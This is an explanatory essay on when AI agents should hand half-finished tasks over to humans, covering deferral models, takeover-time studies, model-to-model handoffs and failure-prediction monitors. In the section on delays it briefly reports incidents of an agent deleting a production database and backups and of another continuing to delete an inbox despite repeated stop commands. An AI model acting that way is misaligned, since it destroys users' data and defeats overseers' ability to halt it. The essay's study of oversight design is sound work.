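Many studies of learned deferral use a simulated human. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, for example, the simulated human gives the right label with a probability that depends on workload, and otherwise picks one of the wrong labels at random. The experimenters then know the human's true accuracy and can check a deferral rule against it exactly. But the simulation doesn't reproduce the pattern of human error, because people make more mistakes on hard cases and a simulator like this spreads mistakes evenly across easy and hard ones.

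Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, tested how much this simplification matters. They built simulated experts from the accuracy of three real image annotators over the course of a session, then replayed the 200 answers each annotator had given. Their method beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points with the simulated experts and by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 with the real answers, although the 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers. These similar gains support using simulated experts for image labelling, but they are weaker support for simulating a takeover, where a mistake changes the state in which the human makes her next decision.

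Another approach is to replay a task to the point of handover and let the expert finish it, as Zhang and colleagues did with software in the expert's place. This measures the handover value directly, including in states that no human would have produced. The task must be repeatable from the same point, which is easy in a simulated household but hard in a hospital. The method also needs many runs. Estimating a 60% success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 96 completed tasks from a single state. A human engineer would need 96 working sessions, and would already be familiar with the problem after the first few.

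### Using the doctor's own result

Sometimes there is no need to model the human. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) studies the choice of antibiotic for urinary tract infections. Doctors have to prescribe at once, but the laboratory takes days to find out which drugs would work. The hospital's records of past cases contain the results for every drug, including those the doctor didn't choose. The data covered 15,806 specimens from 13,682 women at two Boston hospitals between 2007 and 2016.

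There were four drugs. Two were broad-spectrum antibiotics, which are more likely to work but encourage resistance in the population. The reward for a drug $a$ was

$$r(a)=\omega\,\mathbf 1[a\text{ works}]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbf 1[a\text{ is not broad-spectrum}],$$

where $\omega$ sets the importance of curing this patient. To let the algorithm defer, Boominathan and colleagues added "defer" to the list of drugs, with the reward

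$$r(\text{defer})=r(a_{\text{doctor}})+\lambda .$$

Here $a_{\text{doctor}}$ is the drug the doctor actually prescribed and $\lambda$ is a bonus for deferring. The algorithm learns which kinds of patient have a high average reward under "defer", without predicting what a doctor would prescribe. That average reflects the doctors' habits, their mistakes and whatever they knew that the records leave out.

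With $\omega=0.92$, a drug that works scores 1 if it is narrow-spectrum and 0.92 if it is broad-spectrum. A deferral bonus above 0.08 therefore makes deferral the better choice whenever the doctor's drug works, even if it is broad-spectrum, so the algorithm gains by keeping a case only if that drug may fail. Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.10 increased the share of deferred cases from about 45% to 85%. The algorithm learned to keep the cases on which doctors did worst. Among the patients it kept at the lower deferral rate, its rate of ineffective prescriptions was 2.0 percentage points below the doctors' and its use of broad-spectrum drugs was 20 points lower. At the higher deferral rate, the differences were 3.1 and 29 points.

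Over all patients, though, the benefit shrinks as deferral rises. An improvement of 2.0 points on 55% of patients lowers the overall rate of ineffective prescriptions by 1.1 points, while 3.1 points on 15% of patients lowers it by less than 0.5. The higher deferral rate makes sense only if interrupting doctors does harm. Boominathan and colleagues say it does, because doctors who get too many computer alerts start to ignore them.

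In principle, the same idea would work for a handover. The reward for handing over would be the human's recorded return from that point to the end of the task, and her pay would replace the bonus. But records of half-finished tasks are less complete than the antibiotic records. A doctor had prescribed for every patient, so the result of deferring was always known, and the laboratory had tested every alternative. A migration log has the engineer's result only for the nights when she took over, and nobody knows what the agent would have done on those nights.

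### What an error in the estimate costs

Any estimate will be wrong by some amount. Let $\hat H$ be the estimated handover value, and suppose it is within $e$ of the true $H$ in every state and at every step. The system works backwards with $\hat H$ to find a rule $\hat\delta$ that would be the best one if $\hat H$ were correct. Then $\hat\delta$ loses at most $2e$ compared with the truly best rule $\delta^*$.

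Write $W(\delta,H)$ for the value of a rule $\delta$ at the start of the task when the handover value is $H$. Replacing $H$ with $\hat H$ changes nothing in this value except the amount credited at the moment of handover, $\tau$:

$$W(\delta,\hat H)-W(\delta,H)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(\hat H_\tau(s_\tau)-H_\tau(s_\tau)\big)\mathbf 1[\tau\le T]\Big].$$

A permanent handover happens at most once, so the difference is at most $e$ in either direction, for any rule. Therefore

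$$W(\hat\delta,H)\;\ge\;W(\hat\delta,\hat H)-e\;\ge\;W(\delta^*,\hat H)-e\;\ge\;W(\delta^*,H)-2e .$$

The outer steps replace one handover value with the other. The middle step holds because $\hat\delta$ is the best rule for $\hat H$, so $\delta^*$ cannot do better under $\hat H$. The proof assumes that the agent's own rewards and transition probabilities are known exactly.

A loss of $2e$ is possible if the estimate is too high now and too low later. For example, if handing over now is worth 50 and handing over one step later is certain to be worth 60, but the system estimates both at 55, the error is 5 in each case. Waiting appears to gain nothing, so the system hands over now and loses 10. If the estimate is never too low, the last step of the proof adds nothing to the bound, and the loss is at most $e$.

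In the three-stage example, suppose the organisation believes that the human costs 8 per stage when she really costs 12. A sound task before stage 3 then appears to be worth 92 if she finishes it, more than the 90 the agent would get, so the system hands over the last stage even when nothing is wrong. Working backwards with the mistaken cost, it expects the whole task to be worth

$$0.9\times(0.9\times 92+0.1\times 52)+0.1\times 47.2=83.92 .$$

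With the true cost, the same rule is worth

$$0.9\times(0.9\times 88+0.1\times 48)+0.1\times 40.8=79.68 .$$

The organisation gets 4.24 less than it expected, which is the average error in the handover value over the states where the system hands over. The loss from choosing the wrong rule is smaller, at 1.62, because even the best rule is worth only 81.30, less than the organisation expected.

The loss of 1.62 is far below the guarantee. The largest error is 12, for a sound task with three stages left, so the bound allows a loss of 24. But the error changes only one decision, where the two options are close in value. Handing over a sound task before stage 3 loses 2, and the task reaches that state 81% of the time, so the expected loss is 1.62. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove a general result of this kind for a system that sends questions to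 a queue of experts. The system's total loss is the expected sum, over its wrong decisions, of the gap in value between the better option and the one it took. Large errors in the handover value therefore do no harm in states where the right choice is obvious. If the organisation in the example put the cost at 16 instead of 8, the rule would not change.

Underestimates of the human's return also tend to last longer than overestimates. If the system overestimates her return in some state, it hands over there and can use her results to correct the estimate, whereas if it underestimates her return, it doesn't hand over and gets no results to learn from. Saketos and colleagues face a similar problem, since their system can check a language model's answer only by sending it to an expert. A few lucky answers could make the model look reliable, and reviews would then stop. Their algorithm avoids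 this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. The equivalent for handovers is to use a high estimate of the human's return in states where she has rarely taken over, and to accept some unnecessary handovers to learn how well she does there.

### People who change

All of these methods use past behaviour to predict what the human will do next, and that behaviour can change quickly. In the antibiotic study, nitrofurantoin, one of the narrow-spectrum drugs, made up 15.9% of doctors' prescriptions in the training years of 2007–2013 and 34.5% in the test years of 2014–2016. The algorithm learned when to defer using the earlier prescriptions, but the doctors it deferred to in the test years had different habits.

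A person's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They replace the expert's fixed chance of being right with one that depends on the time step, which their program estimates from the position in the session and the expert's recent results. The program receives those results only for cases it deferred, so once it stops deferring, it may not detect that the expert's accuracy has recovered.

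Most of the improvement came from the regular pattern over the session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the expert had an unexpected bad spell, raising accuracy by up to 0.58 points. In another test, on chest X-rays, the pattern came from a study of how radiologists tire over a working week, but Mou and colleagues exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The gains in that test show that the method can follow a drift of that shape, but they are weak evidence of how much a hospital would benefit.

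Fatigue is a further problem because deferring cases helps to tire the human. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, the simulated human's accuracy rises over the first few cases, peaks, then declines along an S-shaped curve and does not recover until the next session. On one set of images, her accuracy peaks at between 80% and 100% and can fall to between 40% and 50%. The program can give her fewer cases as she tires.

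After a permanent handover, the human works every remaining step, so the handover value has to include her decline from fatigue. We therefore add the work she has already done, $\rho$, to the state and write the value as $H_t(s,\rho)$. Suppose that in the three-stage task she makes no errors in her first two stages but spoils the third 10% of the time. Taking over at the start is then worth 90 − 36 = 54 instead of 64, while taking over a sound task before stage 2 is still worth 76. For a fresh human, fatigue is a reason to hand over later. If she has already worked two stages on another job tonight, even a one-stage handover is worth 78 instead of 88.

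### When several tasks need the same person

So far, we have calculated the handover value as if the engineer were always available. If five agents are running migrations on the same night, a handover from one of them can leave the others waiting for her, and the handover value has to account for that delay as well as the time she spends.

Saketos and colleagues estimate the cost of deferring separate questions to an expert who has a queue. Their system compares the expected cost of giving the language model's answer with the marginal cost of deferral, which is the expert's fee plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one question to the queue. In the simplest case, no new questions arrive, each waiting question costs 1 per round, and the expert finishes one with probability 0.5 in each round. Joining an empty queue then adds 2 to the expected waiting cost, and joining behind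 four others adds 10. The system may therefore defer a question when the queue is short but not when it is long, even if the model is equally likely to be right. In their simulations, taking the queue into account brought no benefit when the expert could clear every question before the next one arrived, but it was essential when she couldn't.

Social media platforms have this problem on a much larger scale. Facebook has about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Platforms typically send a post for review if its estimated harmfulness is between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng point out that this underuses reviewers when few borderline posts arrive and overloads them when many do. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected loss from letting the software decide is greater than the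 delay that sending it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

They also object to treating borderline posts as the ones that most need human review. A type of post may be harmless on average but include a few very harmful examples that the software cannot pick out. Reviewing that type can prevent more harm than reviewing posts that are all mildly doubtful.

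Both models assume that the expert is always right once she reaches a case, and that the case doesn't change while it waits in the queue. Neither assumption is safe for a half-finished task. If customers keep using a damaged database while it waits for the engineer, the relevant handover value is the one for the state the database will be in when she starts. A handover also occupies her for all the remaining stages, so a task with six stages left delays the cases behind it six times as long as a task with one.

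Subtracting a penalty for each stage the human works, and raising it as her backlog grows, deals with the second problem. Let the penalty be $c$ in the three-stage example. Before stage 3, a sound task is worth $100-c$ if handed over and 90 if the agent keeps it, so the agent should hand it over only if $c$ is at most 10. A damaged task before stage 2 is worth $60-1.6c$ if handed over and nothing otherwise, so the limit is 37.5. For a damaged task before stage 3, which needs only a repair, the limit is 60. As the backlog grows, the agent should therefore first stop handing over sound tasks, then damaged tasks with more than one stage left, and hand over only damaged tasks that one more stage would finish.

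## Can a person take over a half-finished task as well as the model assumes?

The handover values so far treat the engineer as if she had run the migration herself and reached the same state. The formula for $H_t(s)$ depends on the state and her policy $\mu$, but not on who did the earlier work. If she repairs 60% of the damage on her own jobs, the model assumes she repairs 60% on the agent's jobs too.

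A modeller could make this true by definition, by including the person's knowledge and alertness in the state along with the database. But if the state describes only the work, the model assigns the same value to any two people facing the same database, even if one has worked on it all night and the other woke up three minutes ago.

The person who has just woken up doesn't know what happened earlier in the task. If she had copied the tables herself, she would know that the four thousand mismatched records appeared after the second batch, and which repairs had already failed. She can learn some of this from the logs, but that takes time, and the situation may get worse while she reads. Some of the damage will also be unfamiliar to her, because software makes mistakes that people rarely make, such as cutting the end off every long address.

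She may also be out of practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on automation to argue that the better a system performs, the less prepared a person is to take over from it. In the three-stage example, the engineer takes over 19% of tasks. If the agent kept a sound task sound 99% of the time instead of 90%, she would take over about 2% and get roughly a tenth of the practice, all of it on damaged tasks.

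Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that escalating to a person doesn't work if she lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with the problem. Driving researchers have done much of the work of measuring how much each of these gaps harms performance.

### Drivers who take back the wheel

A partly automated car sometimes has to return control to its driver within seconds, for example when the lane markings disappear. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of such handovers, with 4,556 participants. They define take-over time as the time from the car's request, or from the critical event itself, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the means under different conditions ranged from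 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. In experiments that compared a long time limit with a short one, drivers with the long limit took 1.35 seconds more on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard, which can be dangerous.

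Drivers who had been holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to respond. Practice also mattered, as drivers responded one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the pooled times come from drivers who had just practiced. A driver who last had to take over months ago would probably be slower.

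The studies' means also leave out the worst cases, because drivers who never reacted have no take-over time. Among drivers who do react, crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the typical one. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers in simulations by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent. The university's researchers advise designers to look at the whole range instead of the average. If a car gives its driver ten seconds, safety depends on how many people need longer, which a mean of three or four seconds doesn't show.

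Drivers have to do more than take hold of the wheel to drive well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers on a simulated three-lane motorway through the first minute after the automation switched off. This happened every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

For about ten seconds after either kind of switch-off, drivers made few steering corrections. Then they made a great many, and the car wandered in its lane. Their steering settled only after 35–40 seconds. At the study's speeds of roughly 32 metres per second, a car travels about 87 metres in the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds, and more than a kilometre before the steering settles. When the automation switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.

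The sample was small. Merat and colleagues report results for 37 drivers, though 46 completed the study and removing the 12 with missing data should leave 34. No group drove by hand throughout. Instead, the study compares a driver's first seconds in control with the same driver's steering later in the minute, which is close to, but not the same as, the comparison the handover model needs.

A driver can see most of the relevant state through the windscreen and hardly needs to know what the car did five minutes ago, whereas an engineer who takes over a half-finished migration has to reconstruct hours of work she didn't see. However, the engineer can usually stop the migration to read the logs, while a driver has to take over in moving traffic. The driving studies are therefore good evidence that people need time before they perform normally, but they don't show how much missing history hinders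 them.

### Passing on the record, a summary or nothing

The clearest experiments on missing history use language models as the receivers, not people. In *The Handoff Tax*, one model took over from another partway through fixing a real fault in a software project, and automatic tests determined whether the fix worked. Each pair had a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. In an escalation, the weaker model started and the stronger one finished; in a downshift, the order was reversed.

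The receiver got the edited files along with the full record, a summary, or just a message that a previous agent had worked on the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switch points. Its summary results cover only summaries written by the first model.

| | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
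| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Handover with full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Handover with summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Handover with no record | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

(The models' scores alone differ between the two directions because each comparison uses only the tasks on which the first model was still working at the switch.)

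Stronger models did worse with the full record than with none. Removing it raised the success rate by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). Weaker models in both families did about five points worse without the record. For Claude's stronger model, a summary was about as good as no record, but for GPT's it was barely better than the full record. This may be because a summary passes on the weaker model's wrong conclusions along with its useful findings.

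In these comparisons, the files and the receiver are the same and only the information differs, yet the success rate changes by as much as 12 points. $H_t(s)$ can't capture this change because it depends only on the condition of the work and on who receives it.

The harm from the inherited files themselves is harder to estimate. Even with no record, the success rate of Claude's stronger model was 6.8 points lower than when it started from scratch, and that of GPT's was 4.0 points lower. Some of that gap may come from bad edits, which would hinder anyone continuing the task, even the person who made them. The rest would come from the difficulty of continuing someone else's work. Separating the two would require testing a stronger model that had produced the same files itself, and the study has no such condition.

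Restarting was sometimes better than continuing. When the stronger Claude model continued from the full record, it solved 69.2% of tasks at an average cost of $1.61 per task. Discarding the weaker model's work at the same point and restarting would have solved 79.2% at an average cost of $0.90, including the discarded work. *The Handoff Tax* calculates the restart figures from separate runs of the two models. For GPT, restarting would have cost more than continuing ($0.51 against $0.36) but solved 16 percentage points more of the tasks.

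Switching earlier also recovered more of the gap between the weaker and stronger models. With the full record, an early switch recovered 57% of the gap for Claude, and a late switch recovered 39%. For GPT, the figures were 44% and 30%. This fits the idea that inheriting more work leaves more to misunderstand, although the tasks still running at a late switch differ from those running at an early one.

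The same study found much smaller losses in two other tests. In one, the user revealed the requirements bit by bit over a conversation, and escalating with the full record recovered 86% of the gap for Claude. In the other, the models searched the web for the answer to a difficult question, and the figure for GPT was 96%. An early mistake in a conversation or a search may do less lasting harm than one in a set of files. In the conversation test, the receiver was also the first model to see the complete requirements. A migration is closer to the software task, because the first worker's changes remain in the database.

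It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. A model rereads the inherited record at every step, which made each later step cost about twice as much for Claude's stronger model as when it inherited a summary. A person would read the record once, skim most of it and forget some. The model also receives the earlier steps as though it had taken them itself, whereas an engineer would know that someone else had. But this confusion explains only part of the loss. When the researchers told Claude's stronger model that a different model had done the earlier work, its success rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, still far below the 78.8% it achieved alone on those tasks.

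The study's evidence is limited even for models. It ran each task once under each condition and fixed the switch points in advance. A handover rule used in practice would switch when something looked wrong, so its receivers would inherit a worse mix of tasks than those in the study.

The difference between the two directions suggests that what a person needs at handover may depend on whether she is better or worse at the work than the agent. An engineer who understands databases far better than the agent may do best to look at the tables first and treat the agent's account with suspicion. If the agent is better, she may need its record to understand what it has done. This is a guess from experiments on software, but a company could test it by restoring the same damaged database for several engineers and giving each of them, at random, the full log, a summary or nothing.

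### Adding the takeover to the valuation

Mirsky and colleagues note that research on transferring control between people and software has produced decision rules that account for delays and coordination costs as well as decision quality. The handover value can include these delays and costs in several ways, depending on what the takeover disrupts.

The simplest is a one-time loss $\kappa$, which the model subtracts whenever a handover happens:

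$$H^{\text{loss}}_t(s)=H_t(s)-\kappa .$$

This is reasonable if the work can safely stop while the engineer reads and only her time is lost. In the three-stage example, suppose she needs half a stage to understand what the agent has done, which costs 6. The handover value of a damaged task falls from 48 to 42 before stage 3, and from 40.8 to 34.8 before stage 2. The agent should still hand over damaged tasks and keep sound ones, and the value at the start falls from 81.30 to 80.16.

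The takeover loss matters more where the decision was close. When the human costs 9 per stage, a sound task before stage 3 is worth 91 with her and 90 with the agent, so any loss above 1 reverses the choice. If rereading the logs takes half a stage, the loss is 4.5 and the handover is worth only 86.5. An organisation that ignored the loss would still hand over, losing 3.5 in the 81% of tasks that reach that state, or about 2.8 per task. By the error bound from the last section, ignoring the loss can't make the organisation worse off by more than 4.5, because its estimates are too high by at most 4.5 and never too low.

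A loss that grows with the amount of finished work can change the best time to hand over. If each stage the agent completes adds 15 to the loss from having to understand its work, the handover value of a sound task falls from 64 to 61 and then 58, instead of rising from 64 to 76 and then 88. The agent would then do better to hand over at the beginning, unless it is going to finish the job itself.

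A delay needs different treatment if the task keeps moving while the human gets ready. Let $d$ be the number of steps between the call and the moment she takes control, and let $\nu$ be the policy that runs the task in the meantime. As long as the task has at least $d$ steps left, the value of calling her is

$$H^{\text{delay}}_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{t+d-1} r(s_j,a_j)+H_{t+d}(s_{t+d})\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\ \nu\right].$$

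Suppose the engineer takes control one stage after the call, and the agent has to keep working until then. If the agent waits until damage appears to call her, the task is ruined by the time she takes over, so a call is useful only before anything goes wrong. The best plan is to call her before stage 2 if the task is still sound, so that she is ready for stage 3. This plan is worth 75.60, the same as the best clock rule, which hands over after stage 2 whatever the condition of the task, so the delay removes the whole benefit of being able to detect damage.

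If the agent could stop and wait safely, the only loss from the delay would be the waiting time. A safe way to pause is therefore worth up to 5.70 per task in this example, the difference between 81.30 and 75.60. The delay also varies, as it did for the drivers, so the model should average the value over the possible delays. Using the average delay would leave out the occasions when she arrives too late.

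Some agents act too fast for a person to take over in time. Wang and colleagues collected 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, and in one of them a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In others, the transfer of control failed. One agent began deleting the contents of an email inbox and carried on despite repeated commands to stop. We can't tell from the collection how common such failures are, because it contains only reported cases. But if a handover takes effect with probability $q$, its value is $q$ times the usual handover value plus $(1-q)$ times the value of leaving the agent in control. For a damaged task before stage 3, which the agent would wreck if left in control, a 90% chance of a successful transfer lowers the handover's value from 48 to 43.2.

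Neither a delay nor a one-time loss allows for the human making different choices because the work isn't hers. For that, the model needs a separate policy for inherited states. Let $n$ be the number of steps since she took over and $z$ the information the agent passed on. Her expected return is then

$$H_t(s,n,z)=\sum_a \mu_t(a\mid s,n,z)\Big[r(s,a)-c+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,H_{t+1}(s',n+1,z)\Big],$$

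and the handover value is $H_t(s,0,z)$. As $n$ grows, her policy may approach the one she would follow on her own job, much as the drivers' steering settled. It need not approach it completely, since she may never learn some of what the agent knew.

Suppose that when the engineer takes over a damaged task, she often can't tell which backup is clean, so she patches the records by hand three times out of four instead of half the time. Her repair rate falls from 60% to 50%. A damaged task is then worth 38 before stage 3 and 32 before stage 2, and the value at the start is 79.52.

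Suppose the agent leaves a note identifying the last clean backup, and she always uses it. Her repair rate rises to the ideal expert's 80%, and the value at the start is 84.86. With good information, a person can do better on the agent's job than she usually does on her own. A wrong note would lower her repair rate, and the results for the stronger models in *The Handoff Tax* suggest that a receiver may do worse with an account of the earlier work than without one.

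She might also be able to start again from an untouched copy of the old database. She doesn't need to know what the agent did to restart, so a missing history doesn't reduce the value of this option. A restart takes three stages of her time and is worth 64, more than repairing damage with a 50% or 60% success rate. But she can do this only while the old copy exists.

A separate policy is the most realistic of these methods and the hardest to estimate, because it needs records of people taking over tasks in different states with different information. A one-time loss is a single number, which a company could estimate from a few dozen handovers. The separate policy is worth the extra work mainly when a company has to decide what its agents should pass on. In the example, the note adds 5.34 to the value of each task. If the agent writes the note only when it hands over, which happens in 19%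 of tasks, the note is worth writing if it costs less than about 28 each time. If the agent has to keep the note up to date throughout every task, in case something stops it from writing one later, the cost must be below 5.34 per task.

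## Is a high risk of failure a good reason to hand over?

Many oversight systems decide when to call a person by watching only the agent. A monitor estimates the probability that the task will fail if the agent continues alone, and the system hands over once this failure score passes a threshold, such as 50%. The rule is easy to build because logs of finished tasks record which ones failed, but it ignores whether the human would do better from that point. The engineer may well save a migration that is likely to fail because the agent can't work out why the records disagree, but not one that is likely to fail because the agent has already destroyed the only copy of the data.

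### The same risk, opposite decisions

Suppose the agent in the three-stage example makes an error in 20% of its stages instead of 10%, and nothing else changes. The engineer still costs 12 per stage and repairs damage 60% of the time. In a second version of the task, nobody can repair damage. In both versions the agent alone finishes a sound task with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the failure score at the start is 48.8%.

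The table gives the values for a task that is still sound.

| Before stage | Failure score | Hand over | Carry on, damage repairable | Carry on, damage final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 64 | 72.16 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 36% | 76 | 80 | 70.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 88 | 80 | 80 |

The failure scores are identical in the two versions, but the right decision at the start depends on whether the engineer can repair damage. If she can, the agent should start the task itself, because that is worth 72.16, compared with 64 for handing over. It should work through the first two stages as long as the task stays sound, then give her the last one. If damage is permanent, the agent should hand over immediately, because doing even one stage itself lowers the value from 64 to 60.8.

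The first version also shows that a threshold can fail within a single task. The best policy keeps a sound task at the start, when the score is 48.8%, and hands it over before stage 3, when the score is only 20%, because a handover then takes one stage of the engineer's time instead of three. A threshold can't do this, since any threshold low enough to hand over at 20% would also hand over at 48.8%. The best threshold hands over only damaged tasks, which have a score of 100%, and is worth 67.04, about five less than the best policy. The scores are exact, so a better estimate of the risk would not help.

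### Before the damage or after it

A pre-emptive handover, made before anything has gone wrong, uses the engineer's time on work the agent might have done well, since it would have finished 51% of these tasks alone. Waiting until the damage is visible saves her time, but she then gets the tasks in their worst condition.

When damage can't be undone, handing over after it appears doesn't help. An agent that waits for visible damage gets 51.2, the same as it would with no engineer to call, whereas an agent that hands over at the start gets 64.

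Between these two versions, the best time to hand over depends on recoverability, meaning how far the human can still bring the task to a good end. Let $q$ be the probability that the engineer repairs damage. Before stage 2, letting the agent do one more stage is worth

$$0.8\times 88+0.2\times(100q-12)=68+20q,$$

which beats the 76 from handing over only if $q$ is above 0.4. If $q$ is lower than that, she takes over before stage 2 at the latest, and letting the agent do stage 1 is worth

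$$0.8\times 76+0.2\times(88q-12)=58.4+17.6q.$$

This beats 64 only if $q$ is above about 0.32. The agent should therefore hand over at once if she repairs less than 32% of damage, after one stage if she repairs between 32% and 40%, and after two sound stages if she repairs more. If $q$ is very small, abandoning a damaged task is better than handing it over, but the agent should still hand over at the start. The failure score at the start is 48.8% for every value of $q$.

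Recoverability can also change suddenly, as when the agent deletes the old database. The moment before such a step is a natural time for a handover, or at least a check, even if the risk of error is small.

People often get control too late. In many of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, users regained control only after the agent had started or finished an action with serious consequences. Agents work in steps, so someone could in principle have stopped them between steps, but some acted too fast and others had no checkpoint for approval. An alarm that goes off when damage appears would not have helped in either case.

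### When a threshold is enough

A failure score is sometimes all that a system needs. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when stepping in raises the success rate. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent fails if left alone, $r$ the share of those failures that an intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of the agent's successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

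$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive when $p>d/(r+d)$.

The same arithmetic works for a handover if we leave out the human's pay. Suppose that in one state the human can save 60% of the tasks that the agent would fail, but spoils 10% of those it would have finished. Handing over then helps whenever the failure score is above 14%. If in another state she can save only 5% of the failures and still spoils 10% of the successes, the score must be above 67%. Handing over at a score of 50% therefore helps in the first state but does harm in the second.

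If $r$, $d$ and the human's pay didn't vary by state, one threshold would be correct in every state. Shaikh's model comes close to this case because its larger model always has the same chance of success.

Vasudev and colleagues tested how much can go wrong when a system ignores $r$ and $d$. Their monitor predicted failure well, scoring a run that would fail above one that would succeed about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again or warned the agent. On questions that required several facts to answer, even the best form of intervention lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5%. Another model, GLM-4.7, scored 70.3% both without the monitor and with the form of intervention that worked best for it.

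Intervening helped where failure was very common. In a trial of 50 simulated household tasks, a third model failed 89% of the time, and the estimates of $r$ and $d$ were 12% and 56%, which gives a break-even failure rate of 82%. In the full test, the warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. None of these interventions was a handover. A warning can't confuse a person who takes over the way it can confuse an agent, but she can still spoil a task that was going well, so a company would need to estimate $d$ for her too.

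Whether a high risk of failure is a good reason to hand over also depends on what causes the risk. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) disrupted web tasks in ways that people could handle. The disruptions lowered the pass rates of six agents by 18 to 28 percentage points, three to five times the drop for people on their second attempt. When such a disruption raises the failure score, the higher score is a good reason to hand over, because the human's chance of success has hardly changed. However, the people in the study did the whole task themselves, so they didn't have to deal with an agent's half-finished work.

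### Training the monitor on what a handover achieves

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a system loses by relying on the failure score. Most of their experiments used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to find, clean or heat objects. The agents were two small language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The researchers replayed a task to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original run, and then ran each option from there. The agent could carry on, a planning program with expert knowledge of the environment could finish the task, or the system could quit. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 deducted for a handover and 0.01 for each step. They measured each rule by its regret, which is how far it scored, on average, below the best option at each point.

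They then trained several monitors that differed only in what they learned to predict. All of them used the same 26 facts about the task so far, the same learning method and the same method for setting thresholds. The results are averages over 26 runs.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| The utility of letting the agent carry on | 0.451 |
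| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| The expert's utility minus the agent's | 0.152 |
| The utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Both utilities, as separate estimates | 0.069 |

Predicting the agent's own prospects in more detail barely helped, but any prediction that involved the expert removed most of the loss. The expert could fail only if it found no plan from the state it took over or ran out of steps, for example after the agent had done something irreversible. Predicting whether the expert would succeed was therefore close to predicting whether the state was recoverable.

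The difference between the utility of handing over and the utility of letting the agent continue did slightly worse than the utility of handing over alone, because the system could also quit. A difference of zero can mean that the agent and the expert would both succeed or that both would fail, and quitting is right only if both would fail. When the utility of handing over was low, the agent would usually fail too, so that utility was enough to identify the tasks to abandon.

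The failure score did so badly because tasks best handed over and tasks best quit were mixed together all along its scale, so no threshold could separate them. Among points where the score was above 0.7, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was the best 48% of the time. Even with thresholds and the order of the options chosen in hindsight to suit the test tasks, the score had a regret of 0.275.

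Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because it can't add information about the receiver. The usual correction passes a score through an increasing curve to bring it into line with the actual failure rates. This keeps the tasks in the same order, so any threshold on the new score picks out the same tasks as some threshold on the old one. Correcting the agent's stated confidence in this way reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318. Calibration is still useful for a rule that works out its threshold from probabilities and costs.

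The results were similar at six evenly spaced points through each task, where learning the utility of handing over, rather than the risk of failure, reduced regret from 0.295 to 0.098. Handing over was the best choice at most of those points, and the rule based on failure risk did slightly worse than handing over every time.

### The test on 300 new tasks

The researchers also tried the rules on 300 tasks not used in training, with the language model GPT-5.4 as the receiver. After every step, the system chose whether to carry on, hand over or quit. GPT-5.4 completed any task it received, so the handovers were permanent.

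| Rule | Handed over | Succeeded | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 24% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 0% | −0.391 |
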